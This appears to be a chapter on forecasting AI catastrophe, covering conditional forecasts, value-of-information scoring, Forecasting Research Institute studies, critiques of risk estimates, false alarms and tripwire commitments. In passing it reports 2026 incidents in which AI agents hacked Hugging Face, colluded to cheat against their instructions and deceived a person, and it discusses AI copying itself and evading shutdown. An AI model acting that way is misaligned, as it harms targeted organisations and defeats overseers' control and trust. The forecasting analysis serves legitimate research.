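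Some of the response in 2026 followed a pattern that Yudkowsky and Soares had feared, in which companies use a disaster to argue for more capable AI as a defence. In a post about Astra's growing cyber abilities, OpenAI promised to advise outside testers on security controls, but it also argued that models like Astra should be broadly available so that defenders could find weaknesses before attackers did. The argument is self-interested, but it may be correct, because a company that repairs a flaw is safe from everyone who would have used it. The benefit depends on how quickly organisations make repairs, and the National Cyber Security Centre now advises them to do so within hours instead of days.

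By December AISI had tested GPT-6.2 Astra, which solved Zero Energy faster and more cheaply than the model OpenAI had released in September. The pauses may have made its tests and training safer, but they did not prevent the development of a more capable attacker within a few months. People who worry mainly about containment could reasonably consider the better security enough, but people who think the problem is the agents' own aims could not.

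Yudkowsky and Soares give another reason to doubt that warnings will help. After the fire that killed the crew of Apollo 1, they write, engineers could trace the probable cause to particular wires and materials. When an AI system misbehaves, its developer usually retrains it until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding the cause. The July investigation is only a partial counterexample. In six days, three outsiders corrected an important mistaken assumption, which Cotra herself had shared, that the agents' motive was to steal answers. But they could not explain why training had produced agents so willing to cheat and to help one another do it.

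METR has since called for independent investigations of root causes. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* says investigators would need to run the models themselves, interview staff and search the training data for earlier cases. They might also remove parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour disappeared. If it did, a developer could correct the cause and test whether the next model behaved better in new situations. Without such work, a fall in bad behaviour could mean either that the developer had solved the problem or that the model had learned to tell when it was being watched.

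Governments had made less progress on binding rules across borders. At the end of November Burnham promised to put AI at the top of the agenda when Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, welcomed the plan. Both spoke after attacks on their own departments, not after the July incident at a private company. That fits the view that governments respond more readily to harm than to evidence of danger. Responding in this way is poorly suited to a catastrophe that might come without a smaller disaster of the same kind first.

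## Conditional forecasts and the value of an indicator

A conditional forecast is a probability given on the assumption that some other event has happened. The biosecurity experts made one when they estimated the risk of an epidemic if AI matched the best virologists. Forecasters can also use these forecasts to state in advance how much an incident would change their minds, when nobody yet has a reason to exaggerate it or explain it away. Researchers can then rank possible indicators and find out which would matter to people who disagree about AI.

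### Value of information

To choose which signs to watch, a forecaster needs to know each sign's likelihood ratio, how likely the sign is to appear, and what its absence would show. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a Forecasting Research Institute report by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, combines these in one number, the value of information. This is how much a forecaster expects to change an estimate after learning the answer to another question.

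Their formula starts by scoring a single revision, from an old estimate to a new one:

change = new × log(new ÷ old) + (1 − new) × log((1 − new) ÷ (1 − old))

The score is zero if the estimate stays the same and grows as the two estimates move apart. It comes from a proper scoring rule that rewards forecasters according to the logarithm of the probability they gave to what actually happened. If the new estimate is the right one, the formula gives the average reward for switching to it. The value of information is then the average over both possible answers:

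value of information = P(yes) × change if yes + P(no) × change if no

In one of their examples, Alice thinks there is a 20% chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. She also thinks there is a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will show that it can copy itself and avoid shutdown. With logarithms to base 10, the sum is:

| Answer in 2030 | Chance | Alice's new estimate | Change | Chance × change |
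|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 35% | 28% | 0.00797 | 0.00279 |
| No | 65% | 15.7% | 0.00266 | 0.00173 |
| Value of information | | | | 0.0045 |

A perfect indicator, one that told Alice for certain whether the catastrophe would happen, would score 0.217, so this one scores 2.1% of the maximum. It would still have ranked among the best questions in the study for people who shared her level of concern. Its score corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 1.6.

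An event that would change Alice's estimate much more can still have a lower value of information. Suppose an event has a 1% chance of happening but would raise her estimate to 80%. Its likelihood ratio is 16, but its value of information is only 0.0037, because Alice will almost certainly learn only that it did not happen. Rosenberg and colleagues use the term "red flags" for events that would greatly raise an estimate, however unlikely those events are. A government needs plans for red flags, but a researcher deciding what to measure over the next few years would expect to learn slightly more from Alice's first question.

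Rosenberg and colleagues chose logarithms partly because they think a change from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%. The formula alone, though, scores the second change almost nine times as high as the first. Dividing each score by the maximum for that forecaster makes the first change count about six times as much as the second. The percentage of the maximum is therefore the better measure for comparing people whose estimates are far apart.

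### The limit on expected updates

Alice's two possible future estimates, weighted by their chances, average out at her present one:

0.35 × 28% + 0.65 × 15.7% = 20%

This must be true of any consistent forecaster. If Alice expected her estimate to average 25% in 2030, she would already have good reason to say 25%. She can expect her estimate to change, but she can't expect it to rise or fall on average.

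The rule limits how likely a large rise can be. Let q be the chance that someone now at 0.1% will later reach 1% or more. The person's estimate can't fall below zero in the other cases, so:

0.1% ≥ q × 1%

So q can be at most 10%. The limit applies even if the estimate reaches 1% for only a day, because on that day the person should expect a catastrophe one time in a hundred. By the same reasoning, someone whose estimate is 20% can give at most a 40% chance that it will ever reach 50%.

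One sceptic in the study noticed that they had probably broken this rule. They had put the chance of catastrophe at 1 in 100 million, then said on a call that there was perhaps a 50% chance that events in the next seven years would change this forecast, almost certainly upwards. They concluded that the forecast was too low and raised it tenfold. They later raised it tenfold again, "with frankly very little in the way of logic".

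The limit also makes sceptics' conditional forecasts easier to test. A sceptic who puts the probability of catastrophe at 0.1%, and would raise it to 1% after some event, implies that the event has at most a 10% chance of happening. If several such events happen, the sceptic was either unlucky or wrong about how AI would develop.

### Eleven sceptics and eleven concerned participants

Rosenberg and colleagues ran their study in April and May 2023 as an adversarial collaboration, a project in which people who disagree work together to find out why. They recruited 11 sceptics, nine superforecasters and two experts, and 11 people who were concerned about AI. Most of the concerned participants were safety researchers or studied AI as part of wider research, and staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, recommended some of them.

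The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant human extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. For eight weeks, participants read background material, argued in writing and held video calls in which each had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

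The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Even these small changes had little to do with the debate. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because governments or the public were taking AI more seriously. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so their remaining disagreement was probably not a simple misunderstanding.

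The researchers and participants came up with about 250 ideas for questions that might change people's minds. They turned 33 into questions for quick forecasts of about ten minutes, and four into questions for forecasts of about an hour. The following results are for the median person in each group:

| Question, to be settled by 2030 | Concerned: share of maximum value | Sceptics: share of maximum value |
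|---|---|---|
| At least three of five named AI safety researchers halve their estimates | 2.43% | 0% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for a year | 2.04% | 0% |
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 1.35% | 0.90% |
| The median superforecaster puts the risk of extinction from AI at 5% or more | 0.43% | 1.15% |
| Top superforecasters are 90% sure that a technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100 | 0% | 0.45% |
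| AI reliably writes 10,000 lines of code without bugs | 0.48% | 0% |
| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year from 2023 | 0% | 0% |

Each group's most informative question was whether people it already trusted would change their minds. This is reasonable, since those people would presumably have seen good evidence, but it is little help to anyone who wants to know what that evidence would be. If every superforecaster waited for the others to become worried, none of them would change their minds.

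Coding ability was a weak indicator because both groups already expected it. The median probability they gave it was 65% in the concerned group and 70% among the sceptics. The sceptics' median estimate of catastrophe was 0.12% whether or not AI gained this ability. They doubted that AI would want to harm people or could kill everyone, and better coding would not resolve either doubt.

The question about economic growth failed for a different reason. Many participants saw no clear connection between growth and catastrophe, and some pointed out that the US economy had grown by more than 4% a year in the late 1990s. A more extreme question, whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070, gave the median member of the concerned group 8.9% of the maximum, more than any other question. But of the 22 participants, ten said such growth would raise the risk, eight said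 it would lower it, and four said it would make no difference. Some thought it would show that people could control very powerful AI, while others thought it would show that AI had become powerful enough to be dangerous.

With 11 people in each group, only the top few places in the rankings mean much. The researchers repeatedly resampled their participants to see whether the order would change. The concerned group's top two questions nearly always stayed near the top, but most of the sceptics' ranking was noise.

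### Why the best question would close 5% of the gap

The question about METR was the best at bringing the two sides together. It asked whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that the best models could plan effectively to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid deactivation outside a controlled environment. To measure its effect, the researchers looked at every possible pair of one sceptic and one concerned participant. The middle pair, whom they call Blake and Yael, gave these estimates:

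| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| In 2023 | 0.2% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| If METR finds these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| If it does not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

Blake gave the finding a 15% chance and Yael gave it 31.5%. The researchers combined these into a single figure of about 22%, which gives an average gap between the two of 21.7 points in 2030, about one point (5%) smaller than in 2023. A positive finding would widen the gap, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake would hardly change his or her view. The average gap shrinks only because the finding would probably not appear, and Yael would then become slightly less worried.

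The gap shrinks so little because neither Blake nor Yael can expect their own estimate to rise or fall on average. If they had agreed on the chance of the finding, the average gap afterwards would have been the same as before. The small reduction comes entirely from their disagreement about that chance.

A question can therefore settle an argument only if the two sides disagree about whether something will happen but agree about what it would mean. Rosenberg and colleagues imagine one person who puts the risk at 1% and another who puts it at 40%. Both would raise their estimates to 90% if AI caused explosive economic growth by 2030, and both would drop below 1% if it did not. They differ only because one gives such growth a 1% chance and the other 44%. Waiting until 2030 would end almost all of their disagreement. Blake and Yael would still disagree, because they draw such different conclusions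 from the same finding.

Much of the disagreement also concerns what happens after 2030. Sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. But the concerned group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Sceptics expected long delays while robots improved and businesses adopted new technology, and they distrusted arguments that relied on many theoretical steps.

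The groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were surprisingly close. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group a 40% chance, of at least one very bad outcome from AI, such as extinction, the loss of half the population or widespread misery. Rising test scores are therefore unlikely to settle the argument, because both groups already expected AI to become extremely capable and a steady trend would mostly confirm that expectation.

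### Escalating warning shots

One of the questions that received both a quick and a longer forecast concerned two disasters in a row. In the first, AI would have to kill at least 10,000 people or do $1 billion of damage within three days. In the second, no more than three years later, it would have to kill at least 100,000 or do $10 billion of damage. Both had to happen by 2030. The medians were:

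| | Concerned, quick | Concerned, longer | Sceptics, quick | Sceptics, longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of both disasters | 9% | 5% | 0.2% | 0.25% |
| Catastrophe by 2100 if they happen | 37% | 17% | 0.32% | 1.3% |
| Catastrophe by 2100 if they do not | 23% | 23% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

After more thought, the concerned group decided that the disasters would make an existential catastrophe less likely. The sceptics became more certain that the disasters would be a bad sign. For them, the disasters would mean that AI had become dangerous sooner than they expected and that society had failed to control it. The question still had little value of information for them because they thought the disasters so unlikely.

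The reversal in the concerned group is weak evidence about what careful people would conclude. In the longer forecasts, one member gave a 90% chance of catastrophe after the disasters and another gave 6%, so replacing a few participants could easily have changed the median. The organisers also clarified the longer question in May 2023, saying that a terrorist attack would count if AI had made a much deadlier weapon possible. People who had first imagined AI escaping control may then have pictured a different kind of disaster.

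However, both answers can make sense because a warning shot affects the estimate in two ways. It is evidence that AI is dangerous, and it may also lead people to take precautions. An invented example can separate these effects. Suppose advanced AI is equally likely to be hard or easy to control. The risk of catastrophe is 40% if it is hard and 5% if it is easy. A warning shot happens in 15% of the hard cases and 5% of the easy ones.

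| | Chance that AI is hard to control | Risk if nobody reacts | Risk if a warning shot leads to precautions that halve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| After a warning shot | 75% | 31% | 16% |
| After no warning shot | 47% | 22% | 22% |

A forecaster who expects people to ignore the warning should raise their estimate after it, while one who expects a strong response should lower theirs, even though both have learned the same bad news about AI. In this example, precautions would have to cut the risk by a little under a third to cancel out the bad news. The concerned group's quick and longer answers look much like the two columns on the right, and people with ten minutes might naturally think of the danger before the response.

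Conditional forecasts of this kind can't show whether a warning shot or a new law would itself be good or bad. Rosenberg and colleagues note that a forecaster might be more worried in a world where the United States had passed strict AI rules, simply because something alarming had probably led to them. Most participants seem to have based their answers on what kind of world the event would suggest.

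The estimate should also rise when the disaster happens, then fall if governments and companies respond well or rise further if they do nothing. If a question names only the disaster, forecasters have to guess the response, so it would be better to ask about both.

### Conditional trees

A second study from the Forecasting Research Institute, *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), found that a question about both was the most informative of those it compared. The researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters, asking each which plausible events would most change their estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction (defined as a population below 5,000) by 2100. A conditional tree is a diagram of the answers, with branches for whether each event happens and an estimate at the end of each branch.

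The researchers turned the answers into 75 questions, and eight superforecasters gave conditional forecasts on most of them. They then compared 13 of these with the ten AI questions that had attracted the most forecasters on two public forecasting websites. Nine of the 13 beat all ten popular questions. The top five and the best popular question were:

| Indicator | Average share of maximum value |
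|---|---|
| AI causes large-scale deaths and the response is ineffective | 6.34% |
| AI systems take away basic freedoms or assets from many people in a country | 3.55% |
| Revenue from deep learning, the main technique behind modern AI | 1.68% |
| A developer has to try to disable an AI that seeks power | 1.59% |
| Pathogens able to cause extinction become feasible | 1.37% |
| Best popular question: success in controlling AI far more capable than people | 0.28% |

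Among questions due to be settled by 2030, the ones from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. Popular questions are often interesting for other reasons, and nobody had designed them to change estimates of extinction. Even so, people who follow public forecasts about AI may be watching events that would hardly affect their view of the danger.

The exact percentages are not very reliable, because one forecaster can change the average substantially. If seven of the eight superforecasters had rated an indicator at 1.5% and the eighth at 40%, the average would have been 6.3%. The 2023 study reported medians, so its results can't be used to conclude that the top indicator here is several times as informative as the top one there. Metaculus later opened the main question and four of the best indicators to public forecasts on its website (*Conditional Trees*,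 2024), which could provide larger samples.

The experts' forecasts came from even fewer people, only four to six per question. They judged extinction more than twice as likely if AI systems took away many people's freedoms by 2030. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary asked why the experts were so confident, since such an event might also lead to precautions. The institute pointed to the small number of experts and said that this kind of harm might produce a weaker response than mass deaths, or be harder to undo.

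Value of information also leaves out timing. Forecasters would learn a great deal from AI causing mass deaths without an effective response, but far too late for it to serve as a warning. An early test result with a quarter of that value of information could be much more useful if it gave a government five years to prepare. People choosing what to monitor should ask what they would do differently after each possible result, and whether they would still have time to do it.

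### The 2026 incidents and the earlier questions

Some of these questions can be checked against the Hugging Face attack and Anthropic's three breaches. The 2023 study asked whether, by 2030, a developer would try to disable or destroy an AI system costing at least $10 million after it showed "power-seeking behavior". Qualifying behaviour included hacking and manipulating people without being told to. *Conditional Trees* used a similar question with a lower cost threshold and a deadline of 2050.

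| Question | Did the 2026 incidents meet it? |
|---|---|
| A developer disables an AI after power-seeking behaviour | The behaviour qualifies, but whether anyone disabled the system is debatable |
| METR finds that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | Apparently not |
| AI causes two escalating disasters | No, the known harm was far too small |
| AI takes away many people's freedoms or assets | No |
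| Countries enforce an international pause in AI research for six months | No, companies paused some of their own work for shorter periods |

The first question is the hardest to judge. Both the hacking of Hugging Face and the Anthropic agent's deception of a person match the listed behaviour. The cost condition is easy to meet, since in 2023 one participant had already seen estimates that training GPT-4 cost about $40 million. A lenient judge might count OpenAI's later pauses in training, or its decision to shelve a model, as disabling an AI system, but a strict one would distinguish pausing a project from disabling the system that misbehaved.

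The METR question has stricter conditions. Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face stopped when their runs ended, whereas an AI that could evade shutdown would have continued. GPT-6.2 Astra's success against a well-protected simulated network shows that it can break into one, which would help it acquire resources. Someone would still have to show that it could copy itself and survive attempts to remove it.

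If the power-seeking question counts as met, the 2023 answers imply how much people should have changed their estimates. The concerned group's median risk estimate was 30% if the event happened and about 18% if it did not. The sceptics' medians were 0.20% and 0.12%. Sceptics had given the event only a 5% chance by 2030, so it should have surprised them, but their answers did not imply that they would become very worried.

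It is unclear whether the participants have changed their estimates in this way. Those who have not might reasonably say that they had imagined something worse. A conditional forecast averages over every way an event could happen. Suppose a sceptic thought that 90% of incidents that fitted the wording would be minor and leave the estimate at 0.1%, while the other 10% would be serious and raise it to 1.1%. The average is 0.2%, although no incident would move the sceptic's estimate to 0.2%. This defence is fair only if the sceptic described the minor and serious cases in advance, because otherwise anyone could dismiss any incident as minor.

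Earlier experience gives some reason to doubt that people follow their own conditional forecasts. In 2023, concerned participants often said that particular AI policies would not change their estimates much. But a few lowered their estimates substantially during the same eight weeks because the issue had begun to get politicians' attention. The biosecurity experts may instead have predicted too large a change, though a different panel gave the later estimates.

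Both studies also show how hard it is to think of the right questions. None of the 37 questions in the 2023 study was about whether AI agents would work together against their instructions, which was the most surprising part of the Hugging Face attack. Forecasters therefore could not rank that indicator.

McCaslin and colleagues suggest checking whether forecasters update as they expected when the questions begin to resolve in 2030. Researchers could start sooner by asking the same people for new estimates now, before showing them their old answers. They should also ask whether each person thinks the condition in the power-seeking question has been met, because a sceptic who thinks it hasn't can stay at 0.1% without contradicting their earlier forecast.

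## Whether estimates of AI catastrophe are reliable enough to act on

If participants in the 2023 study had followed their conditional forecasts after the attack on Hugging Face, the median concerned participant might now put the risk of existential catastrophe at 30% and the median sceptic at 0.2%. These estimates differ 150-fold, and a government has no obvious way to choose between them. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should use neither.

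### The argument that the numbers are guesses

The argument runs as follows:

1. A government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification that does not rest on controversial beliefs they could reasonably reject.
2. A forecaster can justify a probability by pointing to a record of similar events, a tested theory or a history of accurate judgement.
3. Nothing similar to human extinction caused by AI has ever happened.
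4. Nobody has a tested theory from which to calculate its probability.
5. Nobody can check how good a forecaster is at judging such rare events.
6. Governments should therefore not use these estimates to justify restricting AI.

People have compared AI with the extinction of animal species, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that we can't learn from any of these comparisons whether people will build AI far more capable than themselves, or lose control of it.

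They contrast AI with asteroids, for which there is a usable theory. Astronomers can extrapolate from thousands of small impacts to larger ones, and physicists can use data from nuclear tests to help calculate how big an impact would darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide. For AI, some researchers have estimated how much computing power it would take to match a human brain, but those estimates have no bearing on whether people could control the resulting system.

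Estimates of AI catastrophe rest on judgement, and they vary widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the middle half of AI experts' estimates of extinction from AI by 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%. The median superforecaster's estimate was 0.38%. Narayanan and Kapoor read the forecasters' reasons and found mostly speculation, such as the idea that AI might cool the planet because computers run faster when cold. They also suspect that the experts' estimates are too high, because people who expect AI to change the world are more likely to become AI researchers.

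Listeners can also misunderstand the numbers. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* explains that people inside an AI company can use such a figure as shorthand for enormous uncertainty, while the public hears it like a 10% chance of a plane crash.

### Whether anyone can check forecasts of rare events

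Narayanan and Kapoor support their fifth premise with a thought experiment. One forecaster always gives the true probability. A second does the same but never goes below 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event. They answer different sets of questions, with true probabilities anywhere from 0 to 100%. To be 95% sure that the first forecaster would score better, someone would have to check about 100 million forecasts with a logarithmic score, or about a trillion with the Brier score, which squares the errors. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that nobody could detect a habit of exaggerating small risks.

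The test's design is the main reason these figures are so large. If both forecasters answered the same questions, luck would affect them equally wherever they agreed, and roughly 140,000 questions would be enough. If every question concerned an event with a true probability below 1%, roughly 1,400 would be enough. A forecaster who kept saying 1% for one-in-a-million events would look wrong even sooner, because if 1% were right, there would be only a 5% chance that none of 300 independent events happened.

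Someone who asks enough questions about rare events can therefore detect exaggeration. But a forecaster who judges rare coups or epidemics well may not judge AI well, and on this point Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is much stronger. The results of the 2022 tournament so far do not help to choose between high and low estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 questions with known answers. Individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that assumed nothing would change.

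Narayanan and Kapoor say that anyone who trusts these estimates at all should prefer the superforecasters' to the experts', but the tournament's results do not support this preference. The two groups were almost equally accurate overall, and on four tests of AI progress, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, while experts gave them 24.6%.

### Replies to the argument

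A government that leaves AI unrestricted is acting as though the risk is small compared with the downsides of restrictions, even if it never estimates that risk. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, point out that people who reject explicit estimates have to rely on implicit ones. Narayanan and Kapoor rely on an implicit estimate when they say that restricting AI would probably increase existential risk. A reader commented under their essay that uncertainty weakens the case against restrictions as well as the case for them.

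People who oppose acting on these estimates can argue that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to restrict freedom. This is a judgement about values, and many people would accept it for a ban on AI development. It is a much weaker argument against precautions that restrict hardly anyone, such as paying for a larger trial of novices in a laboratory.

A forecaster can also be wrong about the size of a risk but right about what would change it. Suppose one adviser puts the yearly risk of some disaster at 1% and another at 0.01%. Both think screening orders of synthetic DNA would halve the risk and training laboratory staff would cut it by a tenth. If the two measures cost the same, both advisers should prefer screening. Karger and colleagues propose ranking measures by how many percentage points of risk each removes per dollar. For measures against the same danger, this ranking is the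 same whichever adviser is right about the size of the risk. The size matters when a government decides how much to spend, because halving a 1% risk removes a hundred times as much risk as halving a 0.01% risk.

Karger and colleagues also suggest ways to test forecasts that nobody can check for decades. In reciprocal scoring, organisers divide accurate forecasters into two teams, and each team predicts the other's median answer and learns within days how close it came. If the teams can't coordinate, their best strategy should be to think hard about the true answer, because the other team will be doing the same. Organisers can also check for contradictions, such as a forecaster giving war within three years a lower probability than war in the first year.

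The weakness of reciprocal scoring is that two teams can agree because they share a mistake. Narayanan and Kapoor add that future forecasters could score well by staying close to the 2022 tournament's published medians. The method is a useful test of whether careful people reach the same answer, but it does not establish that the answer is right.

Forecasts of rare events are better evidence when people can check them. The political scientist Jeffrey Friedman told the U.S. Holocaust Memorial Museum that using precise numbers instead of vague phrases improved accuracy most for very rare events. *Long range subjective probability* (2016) scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 about slow changes over 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons but not changes to national borders. So expertise can help predict some rare and distant events, though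 nobody knows whether AI catastrophe is one of them.

Even defenders of forecasting expect it to be less useful for rarer events. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022), in *False Dichotomy Alert*, acknowledge that superforecasters earned their reputation on questions whose answers had a 10% to 90% chance, that the benefit of their methods should fall towards zero as events become rarer, and that nobody knows how quickly. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains".

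### When a rough estimate is good enough

How reliable an estimate has to be depends on what someone wants to do with it. Suppose that a precaution costs C a year and would completely prevent a disaster that would cost L. Without it, the average yearly loss is the probability of the disaster, p, multiplied by L. The precaution is worth its cost when that loss is larger than C, or:

p > C ÷ L

Under the cost-loss rule, a fully effective precaution is justified if it costs less than the probability of the loss times its size. The earlier forecast put the yearly risk of a human-caused outbreak at 0.3%, rising to 0.7% if a new trial found a fivefold uplift for novices. Assuming a loss of $1 trillion, that trial result would raise the justified spending on such a precaution from $3 billion to $7 billion a year.

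Few precautions work completely. If one prevents only a share e of disasters, the most it is worth is p × e × L. The table also shows what happens if the 0.7% estimate is five times too high or five times too low:

| True yearly risk | Worth of a fully effective precaution | Worth of a 40% effective precaution |
|---|---|---|
| 0.14% | $1.4 billion | $0.56 billion |
| 0.3% | $3 billion | $1.2 billion |
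| 0.7% | $7 billion | $2.8 billion |
| 3.5% | $35 billion | $14 billion |

Even a very rough estimate can be good enough to act on when the precaution is cheap. A programme that costs $500 million a year is worth funding in every row, so a government could approve it without knowing which row is correct. A $20 billion programme is worth funding only if the risk is at the top of the range and the programme would prevent more than about 57% of disasters.

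Between these extremes, a better estimate can be worth a lot of money. Suppose a precaution costs $5 billion a year and would fully prevent a $1 trillion catastrophe, whose annual risk is equally likely to be 0.3% or 0.7%. On average, the precaution would only break even. A government that knew the true risk would buy it only if the risk were 0.7%, for a net gain of $2 billion, so the information is worth $1 billion a year on average. A study with just a 1% chance of finding out which risk is correct would be worth $10 million, about five times what the first novice trial cost.

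When forecasters are unsure of a probability, spending decisions should use the average of the values they think possible. Someone who thinks that 0.01%, 0.1% and 10% are equally likely should use 3.4%, although the middle value is 0.1%. Narayanan and Kapoor treat this as a source of inflated estimates, because common scoring rules reward the average. The average is still the right number for spending, but it depends almost entirely on the highest guess, so that guess needs the best justification.

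Judging precautions by multiplying a catastrophe's probability by its loss gives absurd advice if the loss is unlimited. Some people count extinction as the loss of everyone who might ever live, which would make almost any probability enough to justify almost any precaution. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal happiness makes it rational to believe in God. Tetlock and colleagues similarly warn that a strict "better safe than sorry" policy would let anyone with a frightening story block a technology, including the Large Hadron Collider. A precaution may also create dangers of its own. If nobody can tell whether it would raise or lower the risk of extinction, a larger loss doesn't strengthen the case for it.

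### The cost of false alarms

A government that wants to catch more disasters has to accept more false alarms. Tetlock and colleagues illustrate this with hypothetical figures, loosely based on forecasters' results on ordinary political questions:

| Share of real events caught | False positive rate, superforecasters | False positive rate, other forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16% | 31% |
| 84% | 50% | 67% |
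| 99% | 90% | 96% |

To catch 99% of events, even superforecasters would have to raise the alarm in 90% of the cases where no event occurred, so people would learn almost nothing from an alarm. Tetlock and colleagues want forecasters to focus on accuracy and policymakers to decide how many false alarms are tolerable. If forecasters exaggerate to make governments listen, nobody can separate their evidence from their values.

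False alarms can also make people less willing to respond. Suppose people act on 90% of alarms from a system that catches half of all disasters, but on only 50% of alarms from a more sensitive system that catches 84%. The more sensitive system then protects them in 42% of disasters, compared with 45% for the first.

Evidence is mixed on whether false alarms make people less likely to respond to later warnings. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), Simmons and Sutter found that American tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas with a higher rate of false alarms. But *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019), a survey by Lim, Liu and Egnoto of people in the south-eastern United States, found that a county's false alarm rate did not predict whether people said they took protective action. Casualty figures don't rely on people's own accounts of what they did, but areas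 with many false alarms may be more dangerous for other reasons.

Companies would probably tolerate far fewer false alarms about AI than families tolerate about tornadoes, because a tornado warning can mean a short time in a shelter, while an AI warning might delay a product for months. Governments can reduce this problem by starting with measures that place little burden on companies and by stating the probability of a catastrophe. If officials announce a 2% risk and nothing happens, that does not show that they were wrong.

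### Warnings that prevent their own confirmation

A warning that leads people to prevent a disaster can look like a false alarm. In the 1990s many computer programs stored years as two digits, so they might have treated 2000 as 1900. Experts warned of failures in banks, power grids and air traffic control. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, by common estimates, and very little went wrong on 1 January 2000.

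People still disagree about whether fixing the Y2K bug prevented a disaster. Many programmers say it did. Sceptics point out that Italy and South Korea did much less and also had few serious problems. Defenders reply that such countries relied less on old, custom software and benefited from fixes that software companies had already made for customers everywhere. The comparison suggests that some of the spending was unnecessary, but not that a large bank could safely have done nothing.

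The quiet new year is weak evidence about whether the danger was real. Suppose the danger was equally likely to be real or imaginary, and repairs had a 95% chance of preventing a real disaster. A quiet day was then 95% likely if the danger was real and certain if it was not. A quiet day therefore lowers the probability that the danger was real from 50% to only about 49%.

Ordinary scoring penalizes forecasters for useful warnings. A forecaster who gives a disaster a 60% chance and persuades everyone to prevent it will score worse than one who said 1%. To avoid this, forecasters can give one probability with a precaution and another without it. But only one of those situations will happen, so nobody can score the other forecast. Karger and colleagues face the same difficulty when they ask teams to predict how a risk would change if a government adopted a policy immediately.

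Testing an unprotected copy can provide some of the missing evidence. Before 2000, engineers could set the clock forward on an unrepaired computer and see whether it failed. AISI similarly tests AI models with their safeguards switched off. These tests can show that a fault or ability exists, but not how far the damage would have spread.

"Without precautions" is harder to define for AI than for asteroids. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay noted that companies make AI systems more controllable as a normal part of making a product. Two forecasters may disagree because only one of them includes this work, so forecasters should list the precautions they assume.

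### The evidence dilemma and automatic tripwires

The International AI Safety Report (2026), written by an international group of experts, describes an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act on early, limited evidence may impose measures that prove unnecessary or ineffective, but if they wait for strong evidence, the harm may come first.

One response is to agree on precautions before the evidence arrives but adopt the expensive ones only if it does. Karnofsky, in a primer for the Carnegie Endowment (2024), calls these agreements if-then commitments. His tripwires are the capabilities that would trigger the expensive precautions. A sceptic who doubts that AI will ever gain one of these capabilities can accept such a commitment, because they would expect it to cost very little.

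Whoever sets a capability threshold has to judge how dangerous the capability would be, even though the threshold itself contains no probability. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* considers risk thresholds, which limit risk directly. For example, a model must not raise the chance of a certain amount of criminal damage by more than a set number of percentage points. The paper finds risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds but harder to use. Narayanan and Kapoor's objections apply fully to risk thresholds, since a developer would need a reliable probability estimate before every release. Regulators could instead use rough risk estimates to choose a capability threshold, then test for the capability.

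*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) asked experts for their views on 98 statements. The experts generally wanted several types of threshold, each with its own purpose, but disagreed about how many there should be and how to set them.

A tripwire that automatically stops a model can be triggered at the wrong time. If a government had tied one to the Virology Capabilities Test in early 2025, o3 would have triggered it within months, even though there was good reason to doubt that the test measured practical ability. Karnofsky anticipated this kind of problem in his tripwire paper for the Carnegie Endowment, which says that further analysis may undermine the case for any of his proposals.

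Fixed triggers can also miss dangerous systems. A paper from the Carnegie Endowment (2025) warns that rules based on a model's characteristics, such as the computing power used in training, may quickly go out of date because a system's abilities increasingly depend on the software around the model and the computing power available when it runs. *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* adds that a limit on training compute gives companies another reason to find ways to use less of it. Similarly, a developer that would have to delay a model after a bad test result has a reason to test it less thoroughly.

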